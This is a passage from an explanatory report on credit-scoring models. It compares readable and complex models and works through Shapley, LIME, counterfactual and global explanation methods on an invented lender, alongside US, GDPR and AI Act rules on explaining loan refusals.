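Additive models perform nearly as well as the complex ones, which broadly supports Rudin's argument, but logistic regression can fall well behind. The German results are too uncertain to show a difference, because scores varied by about 0.02 between test runs and the leading model changed with the settings. Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM, so the large gaps they found are between the newest complex models and the oldest type of readable model. A good additive model would probably close part of that gap, but it isn't clear how much.

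AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so it doesn't show whether the model forecasts the right number of defaults. TabPFN-3 forecast too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. A bank can correct such an error by recalibrating the model, but it has to check for the error first.

### What direction constraints cost

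Direction constraints reduce AUC only slightly on large loan portfolios. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without these constraints on five public datasets, using three programs each time. The losses below are percentages of the unconstrained model's AUC, so a 2% loss would lower an AUC of 0.750 to 0.735.

| Data | Training / test records | Constrained features | Average AUC loss |
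|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 / 225,277 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 / 45,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German credit | 700 / 300 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 / 9,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 / 3,151 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

In the Polish data, the constraints also made the predicted probabilities about 13% less accurate by Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints, XGBoost lost 8.6% of its AUC on average. Developers should therefore leave a feature unconstrained if they aren't sure of the direction of its effect. Age is a typical case, since risk may be highest for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers.

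Constraints also change some borrowers' scores more than others. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained XGBoost models on Lending Club data. The constraints pulled everyone's estimated default risk toward the average, and the estimates fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid. The team concluded that this would not, in principle, harm access to credit. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, two of its members, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, put the loss of accuracy "in the second decimal" and report that the main factors stayed largely the same. They also report that some low-risk borrowers, often younger people with higher incomes, received higher risk estimates. A firm that adds constraints should therefore check which customers move across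 its approval line.

Constrained trees can still outperform a traditional scorecard. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (2020), Wang, Lesner and colleagues at the software company Intuit measured a 7% advantage on the K-S statistic, another measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers.

### What a gap of 0.01 means in money

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender for €10,000 each, and 1,000 of them would default, costing the lender €6,000 each. The lender approves the 8,000 applicants with the lowest estimated risk. The scores of applicants who would default and those who would repay follow two bell curves of equal width.

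If the lender approved people at random, it would lend to 800 future defaulters. A model with an AUC of 0.75 would reduce that to about 505, and one with 0.76 to about 490. The better model would avoid 15 more defaults, saving €90,000 on €80 million of lending, and would approve 15 more people who would repay. For a bank with a million applicants, the saving would be €9 million. A model with an AUC of 0.70 would approve about 70 more defaulters than one with 0.75, at a cost of about €430,000.

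A gap of 0.01 could justify the cost of validating and explaining a complex model at a large bank, but it may not at a small lender. Errors in the predicted default rates can easily matter more. If the lender's model underestimated the default rate by 1.42 percentage points, as TabPFN-3 did on average, about 114 more of the 8,000 borrowers would default than planned, causing roughly €680,000 in losses that the lender hadn't set money aside for.

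### Making the firm justify the complexity

In 2023, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates banking supervision in the EU, gave advice on the complexity of models that banks use to calculate capital. As Schwartz and colleagues summarise it, banks should avoid using too many features, features that add no significant information, and overly complex models when a simpler one gives similar results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could enforce this by making developers justify a complex model against simpler challengers, which are rival models that a firm builds for comparison.

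1. Set aside test data before any training. The firm needs an out-of-sample test, on borrowers the models haven't seen, and an out-of-time test, on loans from a later period. The second is usually harder, because the economy and the customers may have changed.
2. Build a serious readable challenger. It should be an additive model or a well-prepared logistic regression, and it should get as much tuning as the complex one. Rudin complains about comparisons that pit a decision-tree method from 1984 against a modern neural network.
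3. Measure the gap in AUC and in the accuracy of the percentages. Koklev drew 1,000 random resamples of the test records and calculated both models' scores on each, which shows how far the gap could be due to chance. For XGBoost on the 300 German test loans, the estimated loss from constraints ranged from –1.0% to 3.2%. For the 225,277 Lending Club loans, it ranged from 0.1% to 0.2%.
4. Try to close the gap. The complex model is useful here even if the firm never deploys it. Schwartz and colleagues used one to pick the ten features for their readable model. The invented lender would find that its logistic regression goes wrong on one combination, and a single pair term would fix it.
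5. Translate the remaining gap into loans, losses and people affected, and set this against the cost of explaining the complex model at the required level.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that firms repeat the comparison in scenarios with very different inputs. A complex model that leads by 0.01 in normal years but falls behind in a recession would be hard to justify. A firm could manipulate the comparison by building a poor challenger, so a supervisor should ask to see the challenger and might have the validation team build it.

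### An exception for clearly better models

If the complex model still performs better but the firm can't explain it as well as its use requires, a supervisor has to decide whether to allow it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors could sometimes do so if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They argue that a ban could keep banks and insurers from managing risks well and serving customers better. The proposal is their own and doesn't bind the Bank for International Settlements or any supervisor.

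They attach several conditions. The model should fall only a little short of the explainability standard, and the supervisor should consider how risky its use is. The firm would frequently test whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, outside parties would also test it, and the firm would keep monitoring its outputs. The firm might need stricter data management and more human oversight. Circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme situations, would add protection. If a failure could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm should be ready to stop using the model quickly.

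Models that calculate a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, would face additional limits. A model that estimates lower risk lets the bank hold less capital. Schwartz and colleagues cite research by Alonso and Carbo in which machine learning cut capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%, so banks have a strong motive to use it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow such models only for certain types of risk or loan, or set a stricter output floor, which is a minimum based on the standard formula. If the formula requires €100 million and a bank's model requires €60 million, a 75% floor makes the bank hold €75 million. Raising the floor to 85% for complex models would increase that to €85 million.

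One objection to the proposal is that few complex models may qualify. Complex models may not always predict better than readable ones, according to the Canadian report that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use for their factors on explanation. In the credit studies above, additive models were within about 0.013 of the complex models, so they were hardly "unambiguously and significantly" worse. The proposal sets no threshold, so firms and supervisors would have to argue about each case.

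The safeguards also don't replace an explanation. The lender whose model kept refusing everyone in one town after a new employer had arrived would get the same stable result in every test. A circuit breaker wouldn't trigger, because nothing extreme happened, and a reviewer who saw only the score would have little reason to overrule it. Requiring that the model fall only a little short on explainability helps only if the unexplained part isn't the reason the customer needs. For lending, it would be sensible to allow exceptions to how detailed an explanation validators get, but not to the requirement to identify the key factors behind a refusal.

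Banks could object that a stricter capital floor penalizes them for using a better model. If the floor cancels the whole saving, a bank may keep its old model for capital even though it knows the new one measures risk better. But a supervisor who can't fully check a model has reason to limit how much capital a bank can save by using it, because depositors and the public would bear part of the losses from an error.

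A bank must stop using a faulty model quickly, but it can't stop making loan decisions while it investigates. If it has built the readable challenger well and kept it up to date, the bank can switch to it the same day.

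## Finding the factors behind a single decision

The common methods for finding the key factors behind a complex model's decision either divide the model's estimate among the features or look for a change that would have reversed the decision. The invented lender's eight-row table is small enough to check the methods' results by hand. The examples below use the applicant with high debt, a recent missed payment and a short account history, whom the lender refused at an estimate of 30%.

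### Dividing the estimate among the features

An applicant with none of the three features has an estimated risk of 4%, which leaves 26 points to explain. The simplest approach is to start from that applicant and add each feature on its own. High debt adds 4 points, a missed payment 6 and a short history 2, for a total of only 12. Another approach is to start from the refused applicant and remove each feature on its own. The estimate falls by 18 points without the debt, 20 without the missed payment and 6 without the short history, for a total of 44, far more than 26.

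Interactions between features cause both errors. High debt and a missed payment together add 10 points beyond their separate effects, and having all three features adds another 4. Adding a single feature to a clean record misses these extra points. Removing each feature in turn from the refused applicant's record counts the 10 points twice and the 4 points three times, because each removal takes away all the extra points that depend on that feature.

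Shapley values solve this problem. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them to share a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a loan, the lender starts from the applicant with none of the features and adds the three one at a time, noting how much the estimate rises each time. The result depends on the order, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

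| Order of adding | High debt | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, payment, history | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Debt, history, payment | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Payment, debt, history | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Payment, history, debt | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| History, debt, payment | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| History, payment, debt | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| **Average** | **10.3** | **12.3** | **3.3** |

Each row adds up to 26, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The method splits every interaction equally among the features involved. Debt gets the 4 points it adds on its own, half of the 10-point interaction between two features, and a third of the 4-point interaction among three.

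The general formula for the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every group T of the other features, including the empty group. |T| is the number of features in the group, and v(T) is the model's estimate when only the features in T have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For debt, the formula gives 4 × 1/3 + 14 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/6 + 18 × 1/3, or 10.3.

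Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They consider explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, and an absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its number must not fall.

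The proof applies only once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. The invented lender defined "absent" as having no high debt, no missed payment and a long history, but it could have compared the applicant with someone else.

### How the reference case changes the answer

Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with somebody who also has a missed payment but neither of the other features. That person's estimated risk is 10%, so there are only 20 points to explain. Debt adds 14 points if it comes before the short history and 18 if it comes after, so it gets the average, 16, and the short history gets the remaining 4. The missed payment, which was the largest factor in the earlier comparison, now gets 0 because both people have one.

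| Reference case | Its estimate | High debt | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 4% | 10.3 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| High debt only | 8% | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Missed payment and short history | 12% | 18 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same applicant and model. Each row explains why the applicant's estimate is higher than that of a different person.

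SHAP usually compares an applicant with a large group of people, called the background data. It starts from the model's average estimate for that group, called the base value. Lundberg and Lee also describe DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks, in which the user picks a typical, uninformative value for each input. Such a value can be hard to find in lending. If a programmer chose zero as a neutral income, almost everyone's income would count in their favour, including the incomes of people the bank refused for earning too little.

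The choice of background data can also hide a factor by accident. In the earlier example, the lender's model refused everyone in a town whose factory had closed. If a branch manager compares each refused applicant with other customers of the same branch, who all live in the town, "town" gets an attribution of zero. If the manager compares them with applicants from the whole country, "town" tops the list. A firm should therefore choose one reference group for each purpose before it sees the results, and give the reason for its choice. For a refusal, the group should at least include people the lender would approve, since the applicant wants to know how they differed from those people.

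### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works in four steps.

1. Create many variations of the applicant by changing some of the features.
2. Run the complex model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that is larger the more it resembles the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually an additive one, to the results, so that it is most accurate where the weights are largest.

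In Lundberg and Lee's notation, LIME fits a simple model g by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how far g is from the complex model f, using the weights π, and Ω penalises complexity in g. With 30 features, the penalty can limit g to a handful, which makes the explanation short enough to read.

In the invented lender's case, the refused applicant has only seven possible variations. Suppose LIME halves a variation's weight for every feature that differs from the applicant's. The best-fitting additive model then assigns 12.4 points to debt, 14.4 to the missed payment and 3.8 to the short history. It estimates the applicant's risk at about 28% instead of 30%, and the risk of someone with none of the features at about −3%, which is impossible. However, LIME is meant to be accurate only near the applicant.

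The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall. If each difference cuts the weight to a tenth, LIME's result depends mostly on the closest variations and comes to 16.4, 18.4 and 5.3, close to the results of removing one feature at a time. If all the cases count equally, LIME gives 10, 12 and 3. The ranking is the same in both, but might not be with more features. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, because the resulting attributions may not add up to the model's output, or may fall when a feature's contribution has risen.

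### How SHAP copes with many features

Three features have six possible orders and eight combinations. Thirty features have over a billion combinations, and one older way of using Shapley values requires training a new model for each. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), a comparison of explanation methods, describes the exact calculation as NP-hard. In practice, this means nobody knows an algorithm that is fast for every model, so SHAP estimates the values instead.

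SHAP avoids retraining by filling in the absent features. To get an estimate based only on an applicant's debt, the lender keeps the debt, takes the other 29 values from a past customer and runs the model. It repeats this with other past customers and averages the results.

The general version, Kernel SHAP, then uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. A combination with k of the n features present gets the weight

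(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The fitted model must also match the base value and the applicant's actual estimate exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, the regression returns the Shapley values.

The three-feature case shows why this works. All six partial combinations have the same weight, and the regression first pulls each attribution toward the midpoint between the results of adding and removing the feature. For debt, the midpoint between 4 and 18 is 11. The three midpoints, 11, 13 and 4, add up to 28, which is two more than the 26 points available. Subtracting two-thirds of a point from each gives 10.3, 12.3 and 3.3 again.

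With 30 features, a combination with one feature present has a weight of 1/30, while one with 15 present has a weight of less than a billionth. There are many more combinations with 15 features than with one. The software tries only a sample of all the combinations. If it used 2,000 combinations and took values for the missing features from 100 past customers, it would run the model 200,000 times to explain one refusal. Repeating the calculation with a different sample will give slightly different numbers, so two features with nearly equal attributions may swap places in the ranking.

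Some types of model allow shortcuts. Tree SHAP is a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees. Scorecards require no sampling. If the features are independent, each feature's attribution is its points multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

### Correlated features

Filling in the gaps with values from other people's records assumes that the features are unrelated, which they seldom are. If the software keeps an applicant's age of 20 and takes the account history from a 60-year-old, it may run the model on a 20-year-old who has had an account for 35 years. No such person was in the model's training data, so its output could be almost anything, and that output goes into the explanation.

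Lundberg and Lee's formal definition of SHAP values, however, says that when only some features are known, the estimate should be the average prediction for people who share those features. If only an applicant's age is known, and it is 20, the other features would be filled in only from the records of other 20-year-olds. Lundberg and Lee treat independence between features as an optional assumption that makes the calculation easier.

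The two versions can give different reasons. Suppose the lender also records whether a customer has ever received a payment reminder, and the model ignores this entry. Everyone with a missed payment received a reminder, and nobody else did. Half of the applicants with low debt and a long history have a missed payment, so the group's average estimate is 7%. The estimate for an applicant in this group with a missed payment is 10%, which leaves 3 percentage points to explain.

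| Method | Missed payment | Payment reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in from any applicant | 3 | 0 |
| Fill in from similar applicants | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the stricter definition, the reminder gets half the points although it has no effect on the model, because knowing about the reminder is as good as knowing about the missed payment. This may be useful for studying what kinds of people the model rates as risky, but it is the wrong answer for a customer, who would be told about a factor that the lender never used. For letters to customers, the independence shortcut is often the better choice, but the firm should check whether it makes the model score combinations of characteristics that no real person could have.

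### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual doesn't need a reference case. For the refused applicant, clearing the missed payment (10%) or cutting the debt (12%) would have been enough for approval, but a longer account history (24%) would not.

This kind of explanation answers a customer's question most directly, but it's more complicated for models with more features. If the lender became stricter and refused everyone at 10% or more, no single change would be enough for this applicant. Lower debt would leave the applicant at 12%, and a clean payment record at exactly 10%. The applicant would need either lower debt and a clean payment record (6%) or a clean payment record and a longer history (8%). With 30 features, the software would have to search 435 pairs, and possibly larger groups, many of which may lead to approval.

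Most real features are also amounts, so somebody has to define what counts as a small change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the example of a customer refused a loan at an income of £30,000 who would have got it at £45,000. Perhaps £4,000 less debt would also have been enough. Neither change is obviously smaller, and the lender could easily prefer the one that sounds better in a letter. A sensible rule is to leave out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger, and to offer two or three options.

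A missed payment is a special case. The applicant can't undo it, but can still dispute the entry if it is wrong.

### From attributions to reasons

Shapley values for the estimate don't directly explain the decision. They give the short history 3.3 points, but the lender would have refused this applicant with a long history too. One way to deal with this is to apply the formula to the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Whatever order the factors are added in, the decision becomes a refusal once both the debt and the missed payment are included. Each of these two is added after the other in half of the orders, so each gets one half, and the short history gets zero. This agrees with the counterfactuals.

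Percentages look precise, but they depend on which customer the firm uses as the reference. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from the IAIS in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The same kind of explanation for the refused loan applicant would attribute 40% to debt, 47% to the missed payment and 13% to the short history. With the missed-payment customer as the reference, the figures would be 80%, 0% and 20%. The applicant can't know which comparison the firm made, or tell from either set of figures what to do next.

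A complex credit model may include several measures of the same thing, such as total debt, credit card balances and monthly repayments as a share of income. If the explanation attributes 3 points to each of these and 6 to a missed payment, the missed payment tops the list although debt accounts for 9 points in total. The lender can add up the related attributions and report them as one reason. The name for that reason must be specific enough for the customer to understand what the model used, such as "level of debt" rather than "credit profile".

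### What American lenders have to say

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers notices in its official commentary on the regulation, under *Comment for 1002.9*.

The lender must give the principal reasons. There is no fixed number, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one, even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that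 the applicant hadn't lived there long enough.

If a model scores an application and a staff member then reviews it, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. Applicants whose score falls in a grey zone and who are refused after the review get reasons from both stages. A lender that relies on a credit bureau's score can't simply pass on the factors that lowered it, because those don't count as the lender's own reasons.

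The commentary accepts two methods for choosing the reasons from a scoring system, and any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. For a scorecard, the difference from the average on each factor equals its SHAP value if the features are independent, so the two methods are the same calculation with different reference groups.

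The choice can matter a lot. The simple scorecard from the first section starts at 4% and adds 4 points for high debt, 6 for a missed payment and 2 for a short history. If the lender refuses everyone at 12% or more, the applicant with all three features is refused with a score of 16%. Of all applicants, 25% have high debt, 10% a missed payment and 50% a short history. The applicants who only just passed all scored 10%. Four in five of them have only a missed payment, and the rest have high debt and a short history.

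| Compared with | High debt | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Applicants who just passed | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The missed payment is the main reason in the first row and the least important in the second. With three features, the lender could list all of them and avoid the problem. With 30 features and room for four reasons, the two methods could produce noticeably different letters that would both comply.

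The rules fit complex models less well than they fit scorecards. In the eight-row table, no factor has a score of its own, because the effect of debt depends on whether the applicant has missed a payment. A lender with such a model would have to use a method like SHAP and argue that its results are substantially similar to those of an accepted method, even though the accepted methods can disagree with each other.

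The CFPB used to have more specific guidance on this. Circular 2022-03 dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms, and circular 2023-03 with the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final, but that it shouldn't enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

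The circulars only interpreted the regulation, which still applies. The commentary makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. The notes on the sample forms, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still warn that a lender doesn't meet its duty by ticking a reason on the checklist if that wasn't the factor it used. A lender that can't find out the real reasons for its model's decision therefore still can't write a lawful letter.

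### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

European law approaches the question through data protection. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. It was unclear for years how much information that meant, until the EU's Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

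A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, contradicting the result that had led to the refusal. The agency refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

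An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. This comes close to BaFin's idea of transparency.

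The CJEU required something closer to explainability than to full transparency. It confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Sending them a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the calculation is complex.

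The Court also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual. The ruling doesn't quite settle whether one counterfactual is enough, since the Court left the decision in this case to the judges in Vienna. The refused loan applicant would learn more from all three results, including the one showing that a longer history would have made no difference.

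Companies can't avoid the duty to explain a decision by calling the model a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal protected information, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. The Court found that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret.

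The woman had an explanation that contradicted the decision, and without access to the model she couldn't find out why. The Court said the agency must explain the difference between the two. An authority that can see the formula can help find the reason for the difference and check whether the explanation is right, which the customer usually can't do.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but in many banks the model recommends a refusal and an employee signs it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers some of these cases. Under it, people can ask the firm for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and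 significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Researchers at AlgoSoc think the GDPR therefore overshadows it and that its practical effect may be limited. In lending, its main use is probably for refusals that an employee signs. The firm would have to explain both the reasons for the refusal and how much the model's output counted. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations to be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

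It is less clear when people can start using the right. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk systems, but that date covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which don't include Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article on dates, which keeps 2 August 2026 for everything it doesn't mention. On that reading, the right already applies. A bank could object that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so no system is legally high-risk yet. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a lender would be safer answering requests for an explanation.

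### A letter for the refused applicant

Suppose the invented lender defines high debt as more than €20,000. It could write:

"We refused your application because you owe more than €20,000 and our records show a missed payment in the past year. If either of these had been different, we would have approved it. We also considered how long you have had an account, but a longer history would not have changed our decision."

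The letter gives the principal reasons, as American law requires. It also includes the data the lender used and how a change in that data would have affected the decision, as the CJEU suggested. It contains no percentages or attributions. The applicant can act on it by disputing the missed payment or paying off some of the debt.

A letter explaining why a lender refused a loan doesn't promise approval next time. Paying off a debt by closing the account and opening a new one elsewhere will change other features too, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. The letter should also make clear that it describes the decision on the day the lender made it.

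## Finding the factors that drive the model as a whole

A lender can give every refused applicant a correct reason and still overlook a serious fault in its model. Suppose the invented lender moves to a model with 30 features, including how many years an applicant has lived at the same address. Of its next 1,000 refusal letters, 300 name a short time at the address as a main reason. Each letter looks sensible, since people who move often may be harder to trace. But 240 of the 300 went to people born abroad, who make up only 15% of applicants. Time at the address has become a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a prohibited one.

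Errors in the data can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose the lender takes over another bank's customers and its system resets their account histories to zero. Their letters would give "short account history" as a reason, and nobody reading a single letter would doubt it, but anyone looking at the whole portfolio would see thousands of histories that began on the same day.

A supervisor therefore needs a global explanation of the model as well as local explanations of individual decisions. For the global explanation, a firm can rank the features by importance, plot how each feature affects the model's estimates, or fit a simpler surrogate model that approximates the original.

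### Ranking the features

Permutation importance measures how much a model's forecasts worsen when one feature's values are shuffled. The firm calculates the model's error on records with known outcomes. It then shuffles one column, so that, for example, each applicant gets somebody else's payment record, and runs the same model again.

importance of a feature = error after shuffling its column − error before

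If the model ignores the feature, shuffling it doesn't change the error, and the importance is zero. Suppose the eight kinds of applicant in the invented lender's table are equally common and the estimates are right. The Brier score is then 0.1058, and shuffling the missed payments raises it to 0.1149.

Averaged Shapley values rank features by how much they affect the model's estimates, rather than its errors. The firm calculates each feature's attribution for every applicant, then averages the absolute values. The table's base value is 13%, the average estimate for all eight kinds of applicant.

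| Feature | Permutation importance (rise in Brier score) | Averaged Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.0091 | 6.0 |
| High debt | 0.0069 | 5.0 |
| Short history | 0.0006 | 1.5 |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used feature importance and SHAP more than any other explanation methods. Permutation importance needs known outcomes, which a lender has only for the people it approved, whereas Shapley values can also be computed for refused applicants.

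Averages can hide a factor that is rare but decisive. If a recent bankruptcy added 30 points to the estimate and one applicant in 100 had one, its averaged Shapley value would be about 0.6. It would rank below the short history, even though it would always lead to a refusal. A summary plot avoids this by drawing a dot for each person instead of a single bar. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, made such plots for a model that predicts the risk of death from the records of 14,407 Americans. Many medical measurements had a low average importance but raised the predicted risk sharply for a few people.

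The lower places in a ranking can also depend on chance. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares 100 trained versions of a model that predicts credit card defaults. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, but features in the middle of the ranking changed position a lot. A supervisor therefore probably learns very little from a file that lists a factor as the ninth most important.

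### What shuffling does to correlated features

Shuffling a column can create impossible applicants, just as SHAP can when it fills gaps with other people's values, so part of the measured error is a poor guide to how the model treats real customers. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model assess pregnant men.

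Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation between features distorts importance rankings, using artificial data for which they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had the same weight. When all ten were independent, random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models all ranked the features correctly. When two of the five equal features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, because a straight line continues sensibly into regions without data. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

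Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives, such as removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling its values only among similar cases. Both measure what a feature adds to the other features, whereas a supervisor usually wants to know what this particular model relies on. In the payment-reminder example, reminders went to exactly those applicants who had missed a payment, and the model ignores the reminders. If the lender shuffles missed payments among people with the same reminder status, nothing changes and the importance is zero. If it retrains without the missed payment, the new model uses the reminder and forecasts just as well, so the importance is zero again.

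It makes sense to calculate both the ordinary and the conditional scores and compare them. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for inflated scores, reports simulations in which the two scores were similar for independent features, but the ordinary scores were much higher for two correlated features. If the ordinary score is much higher, the model's predictions for unrealistic cases may have inflated it.

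Averaged Shapley values inherit the problems that correlated features cause for single attributions.

### Plotting what a feature does

A ranking of features doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, or for whom. To draw a partial dependence plot, the firm gives every applicant the same value for one feature, keeps the other features unchanged, and averages the model's estimates. It repeats this for other values and joins the averages into a curve. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots use the same calculations without the averaging, so each applicant gets a separate line.

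| Applicant's other features | Estimate without a missed payment | Estimate with one | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 10% | 6 |
| Short history | 6% | 12% | 6 |
| High debt | 8% | 24% | 16 |
| High debt and short history | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| **Average (partial dependence)** | **7%** | **19%** | **12** |

The partial dependence of 12 points doesn't describe any applicant in the table. The averages also stay below the 20% refusal line, so a reader who saw only the last row might think a missed payment never leads to a refusal.

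These plots can show whether a model behaves sensibly. For car insurance, BaFin's 2018 study suggests checking whether the predicted probability of an accident falls as a driver's claim-free years increase. A firm should run this check on the individual curves, because the average can fall while the estimates for some drivers rise.

When inputs are correlated, partial dependence can create impossible applicants, as shuffling does, and can also give the wrong weight to real ones. Leaving account history aside, a missed payment adds 16 points for applicants with high debt and 6 for the rest. Suppose 30% of all applicants have high debt, but 90% of those with a missed payment do. Partial dependence weights the two effects by their shares among all applicants and gives an average of 9 points. For the applicants who actually have a missed payment, the average is 15.

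Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this by making only small changes to real cases. Suppose the larger model uses debt in euros. The software sorts applicants into narrow bands of debt, such as €15,000 to €20,000. It runs the model twice for each person, once with their debt set to each end of their band, and leaves their other details unchanged. If the estimate is on average 2 points higher at the upper end, the curve rises by 2 points across that band. The software adds up these steps from the lowest debt to the highest, then shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

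In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) compared accumulated local effects (ALE) plots with partial dependence plots on 200 artificial records with two features, x₁ and x₂, that were almost equal in every record. The outcome was x₁ + x₂², so the correct plots were a straight line for x₁ and a curve for x₂. For a decision tree with 100 end points, the ALE plots were close to correct. The partial dependence plots were badly wrong because they relied on the tree's output for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occurred in the data. When Apley repeated the test with a neural network on 50 new datasets, the ALE plots were accurate every time, while the partial dependence plots were often useless.

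ALE plots also need fewer runs of the model. With 50 points per feature, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

But single-feature plots don't work well when the model depends heavily on combinations of features. If a model multiplies two correlated features whose averages are zero, the partial dependence plot for each is flat and the ALE plot is U-shaped. Apley thinks it is unclear which plot is more meaningful, and advises against reading single-feature plots on their own in such cases.

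### Surrogate models and how well they fit

TREPAN, the surrogate method that BaFin's study names, builds its decision tree by putting questions to the neural network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe how it works:

1. It replaces the real outcomes in the training data with the network's answers, because the tree should imitate the network.
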